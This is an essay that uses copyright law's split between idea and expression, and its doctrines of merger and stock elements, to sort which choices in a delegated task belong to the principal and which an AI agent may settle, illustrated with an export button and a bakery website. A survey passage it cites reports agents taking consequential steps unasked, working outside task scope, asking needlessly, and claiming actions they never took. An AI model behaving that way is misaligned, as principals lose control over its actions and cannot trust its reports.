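# Which choices belong to the principal and which to the AI when tasks are delegated

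## Why delegated tasks leave choices open

Delegating to an AI means giving a software system a task to do on someone's behalf, usually in a sentence or two of ordinary language. The person describes a result and the system works out the steps. For example, a manager might ask a coding agent (a language model that can edit files, run programs and take many steps unattended) to "add a button that exports our customer list as a file".

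Suppose a manager asks for a button that exports a list of customers. Most programmers would consider that clear enough to start on, but it leaves out the file format, the columns and the order of the rows. It also leaves open whether to include customers who have closed their accounts, where the button should go on the screen, and which employees may press it. That last choice matters a good deal if the list holds home addresses. Somebody has to settle all of this before the button works, and the manager may not have thought about any of it.

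The *principal* is the person or organisation for whom the AI does the task, here the manager or the company. The word comes from agency law and the economics of principal-agent problems, both of which *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies to AI systems. A *choice point* is a point in a task where someone must choose between two or more options. *Underspecification* means that several different results would satisfy an instruction. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for the omission of "essential requirements" from a prompt. The wider sense is more useful here because someone has to sort the omissions before anyone can tell which are essential.

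Anyone who delegates therefore hands over discretion along with the work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can satisfy a request in a way the user never intended when it interprets the request and plans, when it chooses its actions, and when it decides how to report back.

### The cost of saying everything

A longer instruction would close some of the gaps, because each added detail rules out some results. But a description that ruled out all results except one would have to contain about as much information as the finished thing. Nobody who wants a picture of a dog wants to specify each pixel, an example from a short dialogue in *Sorry, You Should Not Command the Aligned AI* (Vlach and Schmidt, 2025).

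Software reaches that limit early, because a program is already a compact description of what it does. The programming blog Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) disputes the common belief that specifications are simpler than the code they describe, and classy.dk's *Coding is over. But the specs still need to be written* gives an example with line counts. The developer Drew Breunig had published a software library with no code in it, only 500 lines of specification and 500 lines of tests from which an AI could build the program. When classy.dk's author asked Anthropic's model Claude to build it, Claude wrote 250 lines of Python. The specification was twice as long as the program, even without counting the tests, which would be worth having anyway. This was one small library, so it proves little about large systems.

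Some tasks also leave no time for instructions. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi. The taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action, and it must sometimes avoid an accident too quickly to consult anyone.

Long instructions can make the work worse. Yang and colleagues collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and varied how many the prompt stated. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when the prompt stated only that one. When the prompt stated 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Both models date from 2024, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current systems.

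Leaving detail out of a specification can do little harm. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), removing sections of the specification from five coding tasks had no credible effect on how often the agent solved them. The agent made up for the missing text by reasoning. Without the section of acceptance scenarios (examples of what the finished program should do), it needed 20.1% more turns at the lowest setting for thinking effort but only 2.1% more at the highest. However, the agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, which left little room to detect harm, and the solve rate does not measure whether a principal would have liked the agent's choices along the way. O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* puts the lowest total cost for most work of this kind at a moderate level of detail.

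Even a principal with unlimited patience could not write down every preference, because some do not exist yet. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the formal draft, and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" When the assistant asks what kind of tone, the user has no answer. The user recognises the wish for something emotionally restrained but personally revealing only after reading one draft that feels too intimate and another that feels too distant.

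Kim and colleagues put this formally. Let *I<sub>t</sub>* be the set of requirements the user has formed by turn *t*, and *R(I<sub>t</sub>)* the set of refinements the user would accept but has not yet thought of. The user can state only what is in *I<sub>t</sub>*. When a response names or shows something in *R(I<sub>t</sub>)*, that item joins the formed requirements, so the set grows over the conversation:

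*I<sub>0</sub>* ⊆ *I<sub>1</sub>* ⊆ … ⊆ *I<sub>T</sub>*

Someone who has decided only that they want a poem about a pet cannot answer "what type of pet?" while "a cat" is still in *R(I<sub>t</sub>)*. Reading a draft about a cat may settle the question at once.

Kim and colleagues tested models on simulated users built this way. When Llama-3.1-8B was instructed to help users discover their intents, the share of intents discovered in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%, because the model mostly asked questions that the users could not answer. Qwen3-8B, given the same instruction, offered concrete options, and its share in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Because the simulated users were designed to be unable to answer such questions, these results illustrate the theory more than they test it. The theory also assumes that people never abandon a preference once they have formed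 it, which overstates how stable preferences are.

Research on crowdsourcing, reviewed in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), found that people who commission work often start with an ill-defined sense of what they need. In *Make All Your Tokens (and Your Brainwork) Count*, Ng (2026) recalls that the first versions of many of his apps had confusing screens, and that no amount of time on the initial specification would have revealed the changes they needed. For prototypes, where all the code can be thrown away with almost no loss, Ng would rather spend ten minutes on an inferior specification, then look at what the agent builds and examine its assumptions. For a large system, Ng recommends settling matters such as the database in advance, because a bad decision there is hard to change.

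### Ask, report or stay silent

An AI that comes to an unstated choice can ask the principal, decide and report the decision, or decide silently.

When the AI asks, the principal keeps the choice but is interrupted. A manager who has to answer twenty questions about an export button may reasonably wonder whether delegating the task was worthwhile. Some questions, such as "what kind of tone?", will also get only a guess or no real answer.

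A *disclosed assumption* is a choice the AI makes and reports so that the principal can reverse it. For example, the AI might note at the end of its work that the export omits closed accounts. This lets the work continue while the principal keeps a veto. But the veto is useless if the principal never reads the note, if the choice has already had effects that nobody can undo, or if the report is false.

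An AI should make most small choices, such as naming the variables in a program, without mentioning them. This goes wrong when the principal cared about a choice and learns of it from its consequences. Yang and colleagues measured how well models guess requirements that haven't been stated. In 41.1% of cases, a model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for those that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost double the proportion for stated ones. A principal who has been happy with a model's unmentioned choices therefore has only weak grounds for expecting the same choices after an update.

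Users complain of all these failures. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 reports of a delegated task going wrong because of what the agent did. Agents took consequential steps without asking in 4.2% of these reports and asked needlessly in 1.2%. They worked outside the scope of the task in 7.5% and claimed actions they had never taken in 10.3%. People post about what alarms them, so these figures don't show that agents ask too little more often than they ask too much. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures most common on Reddit were no more likely than others to be ones those users had encountered. Participants also thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice. This finding is more relevant to silent decisions, because it suggests that checking afterwards is least likely to catch the failures that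 matter most.

An AI with better intentions would still face this problem. Vlach and Schmidt count an AI as aligned with a person if it pursues the goal the person gives it and adds none of its own. They treat when it should fill a gap in its instructions and when it should ask as a separate question. An entirely loyal AI could therefore still ask its principal too many questions or assume too much about what the principal wants.

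Choices need to be sorted individually, because sorting whole tasks is too coarse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes highly subjective tasks, such as designing a logo, which typically need a human to specify the values at stake, from objective ones that can run under stricter, binary terms. The export request contains both subjective and objective elements. Users seem to see the difference. In the research for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants treated how much work an AI should do and where authority over consequential decisions should stay as separate questions.

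### What copyright protects

Copyright lawyers have long had to sort the features of a single work. Copyright gives the author of an original work exclusive rights over it for a limited time, so others need permission to copy or adapt it. The usual justification is that people will put more effort into books, music and software if they can profit from them.

A monopoly of that kind needs a limit. If the first novelist to send a hero on a quest owned the quest, later novelists would have to pay to use it or find another plot. If writing the first textbook on special relativity gave someone rights to the theory, nobody else could explain it without permission. The law therefore separates a work's *idea*, the unprotected concept, method or plan, from its *expression*, the form the author gives that idea. Two physicists who each write an account of relativity own their sentences but not the theory.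 TRIPS, an international agreement on intellectual property, has extended this distinction to at least 164 countries.

Copyright does not cover ideas or methods, partly because people must be able to repeat and dispute what they read. Another reason is that an inventor who wants exclusive rights in a method must get a patent, which requires satisfying an examiner that the method is new. Copyright is easy to obtain, so if it covered methods, people could skip that examination. The US Supreme Court relied on this second reason in 1879, in a dispute over a book about bookkeeping.

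Copyright also leaves some expression unprotected. Under the doctrine of *merger*, an author gets no rights in a form when the idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, because owning the form would amount to owning the idea. An author also cannot claim *stock elements* (*scènes à faire*), which are features that are standard or expected in works of a kind, such as the gathering of suspects at the end of a detective story.

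### Carrying the line over to delegation

In a delegated task, the idea corresponds to the part that the principal must fix, and the expression to the part that the AI may settle. The idea of the export request is roughly that staff can get customer records out of the application for use elsewhere. Merger corresponds to a *forced choice*, for which the instruction and the circumstances leave only one workable option, as when the one program that will read the file accepts a single format. A stock element corresponds to a *customary choice*, which an established convention of the setting settles, such as putting column names in the first row. Neither kind needs a decision from the principal. The rest are *open choices*, which neither the instruction, nor necessity, nor custom settles. Whether to include closed accounts is probably one of them. Copyright provides no rule for when the AI should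 ask about an open choice, so these choices need a further rule.

Copyright's distinction between idea and expression doesn't fit delegation exactly, because copyright law settles who may *own* a form, not who should *choose* it. Copyright also gives one person control of the expression and leaves the idea free for anyone to use, whereas a principal keeps control of the idea and leaves the expression to the AI. And the AI has to separate the two before the work exists, without the finished work that a judge can examine. So a court's decision to call a feature an idea is not by itself a reason for a principal to insist on deciding that feature. The part worth borrowing is the procedure of separating the general from the particular and then checking what necessity and custom have already settled.

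*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) argues that legal theory and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems follow human requests and values) share a structure. Both use language to guide the future decisions of powerful actors, and in both, language cannot settle every case. A rule against vehicles in the park takes its meaning from examples, and even with more words it will fail in some case that nobody foresaw. Caputo calls the hope of complete rules "the dead dream of legal formalism" and quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on the two handicaps of anyone who tries to regulate the future, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". People who delegate tasks have the same handicaps. A manager may not know what the customer database contains, and an essay writer may not be able to name the tone they want.

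This is a decent reason to expect that lawyers have developed useful habits for dealing with what an instruction leaves out. But Caputo compares judges with AI models, and the practical subject is how developers should use principles and decided cases to train values into a model, which is different from handling a single errand for a single principal. The argument is also no reason to borrow from copyright law rather than, say, contract law.

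Copyright scholars have examined how humans and AI divide creative choices in order to establish whether the human counts as an author. Hugenholtz (2025), in *Copyright and the Expression Engine*, divides creative work with an AI into conception, execution and redaction. The human picks the genre, subject and style, the AI produces drafts, and the human selects and edits. This is very nearly a division of choice points. The US Copyright Office's guidance also addresses authorship, though Hugenholtz criticises it for underrating what users contribute. In the Office's example, a user requests a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The Office concludes that the user is not the author because the user picks only the subject and style, while the machine determines the rhymes, words and structure. Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, expects creativity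 to lie increasingly in asking the right questions, which strains the distinction between idea and expression. All three work out what the existing split between human and machine choices means for ownership, but none proposes how those choices should be split.

No published work appears to use the idea–expression distinction for that second purpose. The framework combines the distinction and its two doctrines from copyright law, the concept of the principal from agency law, and evidence about gaps and guesses from research on AI systems. No court has applied this combination, and no experiment has tested it.

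## Idea and expression as a matter of level

A principal who wants to borrow the distinction between idea and expression needs to know how judges draw it. They have mostly described the same work at different levels of detail, then asked how much of that detail an author can own. This method developed over a little more than a century of American cases, beginning with a dispute over bookkeeping.

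### The bookkeeping case

In 1859 Charles Selden copyrighted *Selden's Condensed Ledger, or Book-keeping Simplified*, a book containing an introductory essay and a set of blank forms with ruled lines and headings. His system gave the same results as double-entry bookkeeping, but its columns were arranged to fit the business of a day, a week or a month onto one page or two facing pages. A man named Baker sold account books on a similar plan, with the columns arranged differently and under different headings. The heir to Selden's copyrights sued. The lower court accepted the heir's argument that a copyright in the forms must also cover the system, because nobody could use the system without ruling pages in much the same way.

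The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), where Justice Bradley distinguished a book from the art it explains. Copyright in a treatise on ploughs or medicines lets its owner stop others from reprinting the treatise, but anyone may build the plough or mix the medicine unless the inventor has a patent. Selden's copyright likewise covered his explanation but not the bookkeeping system. It didn't cover the blank forms either, because bookkeepers needed them to use the system.

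Congress wrote the rule into the Copyright Act in 1976. Section 102(b), in the U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. §102. Subject matter of copyright* (1990), denies protection to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, still states the rule in much the same words and adds facts to the list, such as the names and addresses in a telephone directory.

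The list in section 102(b) includes both principles, which may fit in a sentence, and procedures, which can run to many pages. Selden's system specified which columns went on a page, and it still counted as an idea. So an idea in this sense can be detailed, and a principal who dictates every step of a refund procedure may still be specifying the idea of the task. Bradley made an exception for pictures and ornamental designs, reasoning that "their form is their essence". Someone who commissions a decorative border wants the lines themselves, so there is no separate method to extract from it.

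### Describing a play in more and less detail

A play has no method for anyone to use, so the difference between a book and a system is little help in finding its idea. Judge Learned Hand (1930) had to find it another way in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures Corporation et al*, where Nichols accused Universal of taking its film *The Cohens and The Kellys* from her very successful play, *Abie's Irish Rose*.

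In the play, the son of a prosperous Jewish merchant secretly marries an Irish Catholic woman and introduces her to his father as Jewish. Both fathers, who are religious zealots, disown the couple, then make peace about a year later over their twin grandchildren. In the film, a Jewish family and an Irish family are poor neighbours who hate each other, and their children marry in secret. The Jewish father comes into a fortune, learns that it belongs to the Irishman, and walks through the rain to give it up. The two men reconcile and go into business together.

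Hand observed that "a great number of patterns of increasing generality" will fit any play, as one leaves out more and more of what happens. These range from the full text to a summary of the scenes, an outline of the plot, and finally perhaps only the title. At some point the description becomes so general that owning it would mean owning the playwright's ideas. The play and the film shared only the story of a Jewish father and an Irish father who fall out, then make peace after their children marry and start a family. Hand thought this too general for anyone to own, and the playwright lost the case.

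A work can be described at different *levels of abstraction*, from most general to most detailed, and so can a delegated task. The manager's export button can be described as a way to get customer records out of the application, as a button that saves them as a file, as a button that saves a file with certain columns in a certain order, or as specific lines of code.

General words can make different things look alike. In *Nichols*, the author's side listed emotions that the characters shared, such as love and anger. Hand found the list useless because "love" covered both one father's deep attachment to his son and a single moment when the other father was overcome by his daughter's distress. Words such as "modern" and "friendly" cause the same problem in a request for a website, because two designs can both fit them and have almost nothing else in common.

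Hand wrote of the point where expression turns into idea, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

### One purpose or many ideas

Judges still had to try to separate idea from expression once software companies began suing one another. Rand Jaslow, an officer of a dental laboratory in Pennsylvania, tried to write a program to run the business, failed, and hired a software company. Its programmer, Elaine Whelan, wrote one called Dentalab. Jaslow later developed a program for smaller computers, in a different programming language but with much the same internal structure. Judge Becker (1986), in *Whelan Associates Inc. v. Jaslow Dental Laboratory, Inc., et al*, had to decide whether that structure was idea or expression. Becker held that the purpose of a useful work is its idea, and everything not necessary to that purpose is expression. The idea of Dentalab was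 the efficient management of a dental laboratory. Competing programs did the same job with other structures, so Dentalab's structure was expression and Jaslow's program infringed the copyright.

In delegation, the equivalent rule is that the principal states a goal and the AI decides the rest. It is short and gives a definite answer to nearly every question. Under this rule, a principal who dislikes the result should have stated a different goal.

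However, the facts of the case show how much a goal can leave undecided. Jaslow told the software company that the problem was keeping records for the business, which Becker noted was accurate but not specific enough to guide Whelan. So she interviewed people at Jaslow's laboratory and at others to learn how they processed orders and what special billing problems might arise. Much of what she needed to know was fact for her to discover, and only some was Jaslow's preference, but she wasn't free to make up either.

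Becker also conceded that the rule may have little application to novels and paintings, whose purpose is hard to state. In a footnote, Becker allowed that the purpose of a useful work may be to do something "in a certain way", as with Selden's bookkeeping. A principal with particular wishes can therefore make the way a task is done part of the goal. But the principal then has to work out which aspects of the method belong in the goal, which is what the rule was supposed to determine.

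Six years later Judge Walker (1992), on a different appeals court, rejected the rule in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the program's requests into a form the computer's operating system could use. A competitor, Altai, wanted its own scheduler to run on a second operating system, and recruited a programmer, Claude Arney, from Computer Associates. Arney brought the ADAPTER code with him without telling anyone, and copied about 30% of the code for Altai's new component, OSCAR, from it.

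When Computer Associates sued, Altai learned of the copying, locked Arney's copy away, and gave the rewrite to eight programmers who had never worked on OSCAR. They worked from a description of the operating-system services that Altai's scheduler used, and spent about six months writing new code. The trial court ordered Altai to pay $364,444 over the old version. Walker held that the rewritten version did not infringe the copyright.

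Walker's objection to the earlier rule was that a program contains more than one idea. It reaches its overall purpose through many subroutines, and each of these is itself a small program with a purpose of its own. Courts should therefore start with Hand's method and take the program apart level by level, retracing the designer's steps in reverse. The trial judge had used five levels:

- object code, the ones and zeros that the computer runs
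- source code, which the programmer writes
- parameter lists, the information that parts of the program pass to one another
- the services that the program requires from the operating system
- the general outline.

At each level, the court looks for ideas and sets aside whatever necessity or custom dictated. It then compares what remains with the other program.

If Walker is right about programs, a principal may have a stake at any level, and the AI can't assume it is free to make a choice just because the choice is small. In Altai, for example, the first OSCAR achieved its purpose, which was to let the scheduler run on the second operating system. Its flaw was in the source code, which a company would normally leave to its programmers.

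The legal reasons on either side don't apply to delegation. Becker wanted to reward programmers for designing a program's structure, which costs much more than writing the code. Walker replied that hard work alone earns no copyright, and cited critics who feared that early companies would monopolize basic techniques. Someone who asks an AI for a website has neither concern. Walker's account of how people build programs still applies, because it doesn't depend on who owns the result.

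### A bakery's website at five levels

Suppose a bakery owner asks an AI for a website that sells cakes online. The bakery has no delivery van, and its shopfront and cake boxes are a particular dark green. The owner doesn't care how many pages the site has.

| Level | Description of the site | Who decides under Becker's rule | Who decides on Walker's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It sells cakes online | Owner | Owner |
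| Service | Customers order cakes and collect them from the shop | AI | Owner |
| Structure | A catalogue leads to an order form, then to a payment page | AI | AI |
| Content | Each cake has a photograph, a description, a price and a list of allergens | AI | Owner for prices and allergens, AI for most of the wording |
| Appearance | Headings and buttons are in exact shades of green and cream | AI | Owner for the green, AI for the cream |

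If only the goal of selling cakes online counts, the AI may build a site that promises nationwide delivery, even though the bakery has no way to provide it. On Walker's approach, the owner has a say in how customers get their cakes and also in the shade of green, a very detailed choice. The page structure falls between these two in level of detail, but the owner has no interest in it. An AI that left the general choices to the owner and made all the detailed ones itself would therefore be wrong to choose the green.

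A defender of Becker's rule could answer that the owner should have asked for "a site that sells cakes for collection, in our colours", but a request can include only the wishes the owner thinks of before making it.

Walker's approach also has a drawback. If something the owner cares about may turn up at any level, a cautious AI could ask questions at all of them, and delegating the site might save the owner little work. The approach needs some way to tell where the owner's interest stops.

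### When a specification may stop

One test is to imagine two results that both satisfy the instruction but differ in some respect. If the principal would regard them as the same job done, the principal can leave that respect unspecified and the AI may settle it. If not, the choice belongs to the principal.

More formally, let *S* be the set of results that satisfy an instruction, and let *a* ~ *b* mean that the principal would regard *a* and *b* as the same job done. The instruction is specific enough when

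*a* ~ *b* for every *a* and *b* in *S*.

Comparing results that lie far apart in *S* is important because the bakery's owner might accept each of a hundred shades of green as a substitute for the next and still reject the last as a substitute for the first.

"The same job" is a weaker standard than "equally good". The owner may prefer large photographs to small ones and still accept a site with either as the one they asked for. Under the stricter standard, the principal would have to make every choice on which they had even a slight preference.

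Copyright law has a similar test. Judge Hand (1960), in *Peter Pan Fabrics, Inc. v. Martin Weiner Corp.*, compared two printed designs for dress fabric. Their arches, scrolls and rows of symbols differed, but an ordinary observer who wasn't looking for the differences would tend to overlook them. Hand thought a court should consider what people would use the design for and how closely they would then look at it. The bakery's owner could judge the website the same way, by ordering a cake on a phone. But a court needs only a general idea of an ordinary observer, whereas the AI has to predict one particular person's opinion.

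That person must also understand what the difference means. Before the lawsuit, Altai's managers would presumably have regarded writing a copied version of OSCAR and writing an original one as the same job. They thought otherwise once they learned where the code came from.

Some choices about the bakery's site are easy to assign. The code could keep the list of cakes in one file or two, and customers would see no difference. The owner probably wouldn't care even after an explanation, so the AI may choose. Collection and nationwide delivery are plainly different jobs, so the owner should choose between them.

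It's harder to classify the choice of whether customers pay when they order or when they collect. An owner with loyal regulars might call this a detail, but one who has been left with an uncollected wedding cake would not. The answer depends partly on how often customers fail to turn up, which the AI doesn't know and the owner of a new bakery may not know either. The test doesn't settle this case, but it does show what the AI would have to find out.

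Sometimes the principal cannot say beforehand what they want, like the essay writer who could not name a tone. An owner who wants the site to feel "warm" may not know whether a rustic or an elegant design is better until they see both. In that case, the AI can make two quick drafts and let the owner apply the test to them. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* recommends that AI systems generate rough drafts to help people discover what outcome they want.

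The essay *AI Assisted Work* proposes a stricter test, under which a prompt is sufficient when the agent can finish the work "without arbitrary choice". In its example, a request to build a login screen with the company's brand kit is insufficient, but adding that the design must match the most popular app on the App Store makes it sufficient. By the same-job test, the shorter request is enough for anyone who would accept any tidy login screen in the company's colours. The longer one might produce a screen that the company dislikes, so removing arbitrary choices doesn't ensure that the principal gets what matters. Banning all arbitrary choices would also lead back to specifications as long as the work itself. Still, the essay offers a useful way to find gaps by imagining an expert stranger doing the task and asking what that person could not deduce. The same-job test can then show which gaps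 matter.

Which choices matter is a separate question from how much to write down. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, 16 professionals who had adopted AI early each wrote one project specification for a human colleague and another for an AI. They gave the colleague broad goals and room to explore, and gave the AI rigid, exhaustive instructions. One participant's version for the AI repeated everything in the human's version and added orders to check in at least once a day and never make assumptions. The participants wrote more for the AI because they doubted that it could infer what they meant, which doesn't imply that they cared about more of the details. Nobody carried out the specifications, so the study can't show whether the extra instructions would have helped.

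### The line is indeterminate

A principal may reasonably ask what use the boundary between idea and expression is if nobody can fix it. Thirty years after *Nichols*, Hand was still not hopeful, and he wrote in the fabric case that nobody can state a principle for when an imitator has gone beyond the idea, and that decisions must "inevitably be ad hoc". An AI is in a worse position than a judge. It has no finished work to examine, and it may come to hundreds of choice points in an afternoon, while a court rules on one dispute at a time, with lawyers on both sides.

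Hand had partly answered this in 1930. He wrote that any line will seem arbitrary but that this is no excuse for not drawing one, and he had no doubt about which side the play and the film fell on. Many choices in a website are just as clear. Almost all bakery owners would leave the names of variables in the code to someone else but set the prices themselves.

The history of the purpose rule suggests that a firmer line would have its own problems. Becker acknowledged the wisdom of Hand's remark but still formulated a rule. It was much clearer than Hand's method, but scholars had widely criticised it as too broad by the time Walker considered it.

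Unlike the parties to a lawsuit, a principal can also settle the matter by saying so. If the owner tells the AI that the green is not up for discussion, the choice is the owner's. This doesn't help when the AI wrongly assumes a choice is its own and never raises it. So the objection is strong against trying to fix the boundary in advance and build it into an AI, but much weaker against using levels to look for choices that a principal might care about.

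### Intentions reach every level and form during the work

In *Intentions have a surprising amount of detail* (2026), Venkatesh Rao describes using Claude to turn an old blog into an archive site. Over 16 sessions, Rao made what must have been hundreds of decisions about taste, architecture and how much risk to accept. Rao concluded that high-level goals guide lower-level choices without fully determining them, and that a goal "isn't fully defined, until the project itself is done". To get what they want, people have to pay attention at every level until the end. Rao therefore calls "one-shotting", or getting a finished result from a single prompt, a myth for anything complex that people care about.

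Rao adds that indifference is also present at every level, which leaves the AI plenty to decide. The details Rao didn't care about were spread across the levels of the project, so Claude could not have taken them all over at once. This counts against the rule that the principal states a goal and the AI decides the rest. It fits Walker's approach quite well, although someone has to find out where the principal is indifferent.

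The evidence is one person's experience with a personal website. Rao enjoys this kind of control, compares it to an auteur film director's, and suspects that many more people are capable of working this way. That may be true, but a baker who wants to get back to baking probably cares about far fewer of the choices than Rao does.

The claim that intentions form during the work is harder to answer, because the same-job test depends on a judgement the principal may not have made yet. The principal can repeat the test as drafts appear. "I can't tell yet" is also a useful answer, since it gives the AI a reason to keep that choice easy to change.

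But drafts may create preferences as well as reveal them. An owner who sees only rustic designs may come to want a rustic site, and would then say the result is exactly the job they asked for. In Kim and colleagues' model, the owner was ready to accept that preference all along and just hadn't thought of it. If the drafts created the preference, the AI has helped determine the idea as well as the expression. The same-job test can't detect this, because it relies on the owner's verdict.

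## Merger and the choices a task forces

Some choices don't depend on the principal's verdict because only one option would work. These forced choices correspond to merger in copyright law, and two merger cases show how judges decide whether an author had a real alternative.

### Contest rules and a jewelled bee

Morrissey owned the copyright in rules for a sweepstakes based on entrants' social security numbers. In 1959 he sent them to several companies, including Procter & Gamble, which never replied. Three years later, Procter & Gamble launched a "Shopping Fling Sweepstakes" that also used social security numbers. Morrissey sued over its first rule, which was almost identical to his. According to *Copyright--Protection Denied to Verbal Expression of Simple Subject Matter* (1968), the trial court ruled for Procter & Gamble because the company had not had access to Morrissey's rules and because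 the rule was not original.

On appeal in 1967, Chief Judge Aldrich rejected both reasons, but the company still won. Its own evidence showed that the rule could be written in more than one way. But the subject was so simple that only a limited number of wordings were possible, and someone who copyrighted "a mere handful of forms" could leave nobody else a way to state the rule. Samuelson reviewed 150 court opinions in *Reconceptualizing Copyright's Merger Doctrine* and found that most judges now take this view, while a minority still insist that merger requires a single possible form.

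*Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry Corp. v. Kalpakian* (Browning, 1971), decided four years later, concerned a gold bee-shaped pin with nineteen small white jewels on its back. Its maker, Rosenthal, claimed that its copyright covered a competitor's whole line of bee pins, which came in three sizes and had between nine and thirty jewels. The trial judge repeatedly asked Rosenthal's lawyer how anyone could put jewels on a bee-shaped pin without infringing, and the lawyer had no answer. Browning concluded that the idea and its expression were inseparable, so protecting the expression would give Rosenthal a monopoly on jewelled bees.

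Yet the two companies' bees had different veins in their wings, and Samuelson notes that another court upheld Rosenthal's claim against an exact copy of the pin. There was evidently some room for variation, which disappeared because Rosenthal claimed almost anything that looked like a jewelled bee. The number of options in a delegated task also depends on how specifically the task is described. Dozens of formats would suit "a file that staff can use elsewhere", but perhaps only one would suit "a file that the accounting program can read".

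In *Altai*, the dispute over copied scheduling software, Judge Walker extended merger to choices dictated by efficiency. In a passage that Samuelson quotes, he wrote that a programmer may in theory have many ways to write part of a program, but efficiency can make "only one or two forms of expression workable options". Other judges have discounted alternatives that were impractical, unreasonable or illogical.

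An AI should be more careful than a court about discarding inefficient options. Judges don't want to force a competitor to write a worse program, but a principal may willingly accept inefficiency. For example, the bakery's owner might want to confirm each cake order by telephone because regular customers like the calls, even though an automatic email would be much faster. An AI that ruled out telephone calls as inefficient would be making a choice that belongs to the owner. It can safely rule out the slower of two methods only when the owner wouldn't care about any other difference between them.

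### Counting the workable options

Let *O* be the set of options at a choice point. The workable options are those that remain once the AI applies the instruction and the circumstances:

*A* = {*x* ∈ *O* : *x* satisfies the instruction and is possible in the circumstances}

The circumstances include the law, the software already in use and any budget the principal has set, but not the AI's own taste or convenience.

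| Options in *A* | What the AI should do | Example from the export button |
|---|---|---|
| None | Return the choice to the principal | The manager wants home addresses in the file, but company policy forbids exporting them |
| One | Proceed | The accounting program reads one format |
| A few | Proceed only if they differ in nothing the principal values | The program reads two formats, and both hold the same records |
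| Many | Treat the choice as unforced | The button could go almost anywhere on the screen |

When *A* is empty, the AI can always create an option by dropping a requirement, such as leaving out the addresses or ignoring the policy. But then it would be deciding which of the company's wishes to sacrifice. It should instead tell the manager which requirements conflict and what dropping each one would make possible.

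Courts have generally declined to say how many options count as a few, though Samuelson mentions one court that was unwilling to let an author own even one of nine possible forms. The exact number matters less in delegation. Judges worry about a small number of forms because the first few authors could claim them all, but choosing an option in a delegated task doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Even when there are only two options, they can differ a great deal, and the manager may care very much whether the export includes closed accounts.

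A short list is more practical because the AI can apply the same-job test to every pair of options, which it usually can't do with a long list. But the principal doesn't have to make every choice that has many options, since an established convention may settle it.

A constraint can force one part of a choice and leave the rest open. The game maker Atari wanted its games to run on Nintendo's console, which accepted only games that exchanged the right signals with it. In Samuelson's account, the court accepted that Atari could copy any code it needed for compatibility, but held that it had infringed Nintendo's copyright by copying more. Similarly, if the accounting program requires a particular file format, that doesn't give the AI authority to decide which customers go in the file.

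### Options the AI failed to find

Rosenthal's lawyer told the judge that he was silent because he was not a jeweller, so his answer was better evidence of how much he knew about jewellery than of how many ways there are to decorate a bee.

A trial judge made a similar inference about baseball statistics. Kregos had designed a form that listed nine statistics about pitchers, and he sued the Associated Press for publishing a similar one. As the Second Circuit (1991) recounts, the trial judge thought newspapers had so little space for these forms that they could select statistics in only a few ways, and therefore found merger. The appeals court reversed because there were many ways to select and arrange the statistics. The Associated Press had found another way, and its form differed enough that Kregos eventually lost his claim. But Samuelson thinks the trial judge reached the right result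 and the appeals court described the idea too generally.

An AI can easily make this mistake. Suppose it looks for a way to build the export button, finds that the project already contains a software library for writing plain text files, and concludes that the export must be plain text. The manager wanted a spreadsheet with totals, which another free library could have produced with little extra work. *A* had at least two members, but the AI stopped looking after it found the first.

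The AI should therefore be able to name what rules out the alternatives before it treats a choice as forced. It has a good reason if the accounting program's manual lists only one format, but a weak one if it found no other format and didn't search thoroughly.

Lawyers disagree about who has to prove whether merger applies. Samuelson finds that most courts expect the copyright owner to show that it does not. Simmons (2020), in *The Five W's of Merger*, notes that accused copiers must prove their defences, and some courts classify merger as one. In delegation, the AI should have to show that the task forced a choice, because it searched for alternatives and the principal may not know that any existed. How hard it should look depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so it doesn't need to search thoroughly for alternative variable names.

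### A single option the principal would refuse

Suppose the bakery's owner asks an AI to move the website to a new hosting company by Saturday. The only way to meet the deadline is to take the site offline all day Friday, just before a holiday weekend. *A* contains one option, so the AI would proceed if it only counted the options. But the owner would much rather wait a week than lose Friday's orders.

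The count goes wrong here because it leaves out the possibility of not doing the task. Let 0 stand for leaving the task undone for now, and let *a* ≽ 0 mean that the principal would like option *a* at least as well as that. When *a* is the only member of *A*, the AI should proceed only if

*a* ≽ 0.

When courts apply merger, they don't count giving up the product as an option. A jeweller could always avoid infringing by not making bee pins, but the doctrine exists partly so that competitors don't have to stop making them. A principal, by contrast, can postpone, change or abandon a task, and may welcome the chance to do so.

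The AI doesn't need to ask about every small expense, because someone who assigns a task accepts its ordinary costs. Few shop owners who ask for a new website would be surprised to pay for a web address. But the AI does need to ask before closing the shop's only online store ahead of a holiday, since the owner probably didn't know that the request involved this.

### Choices the AI forces on itself

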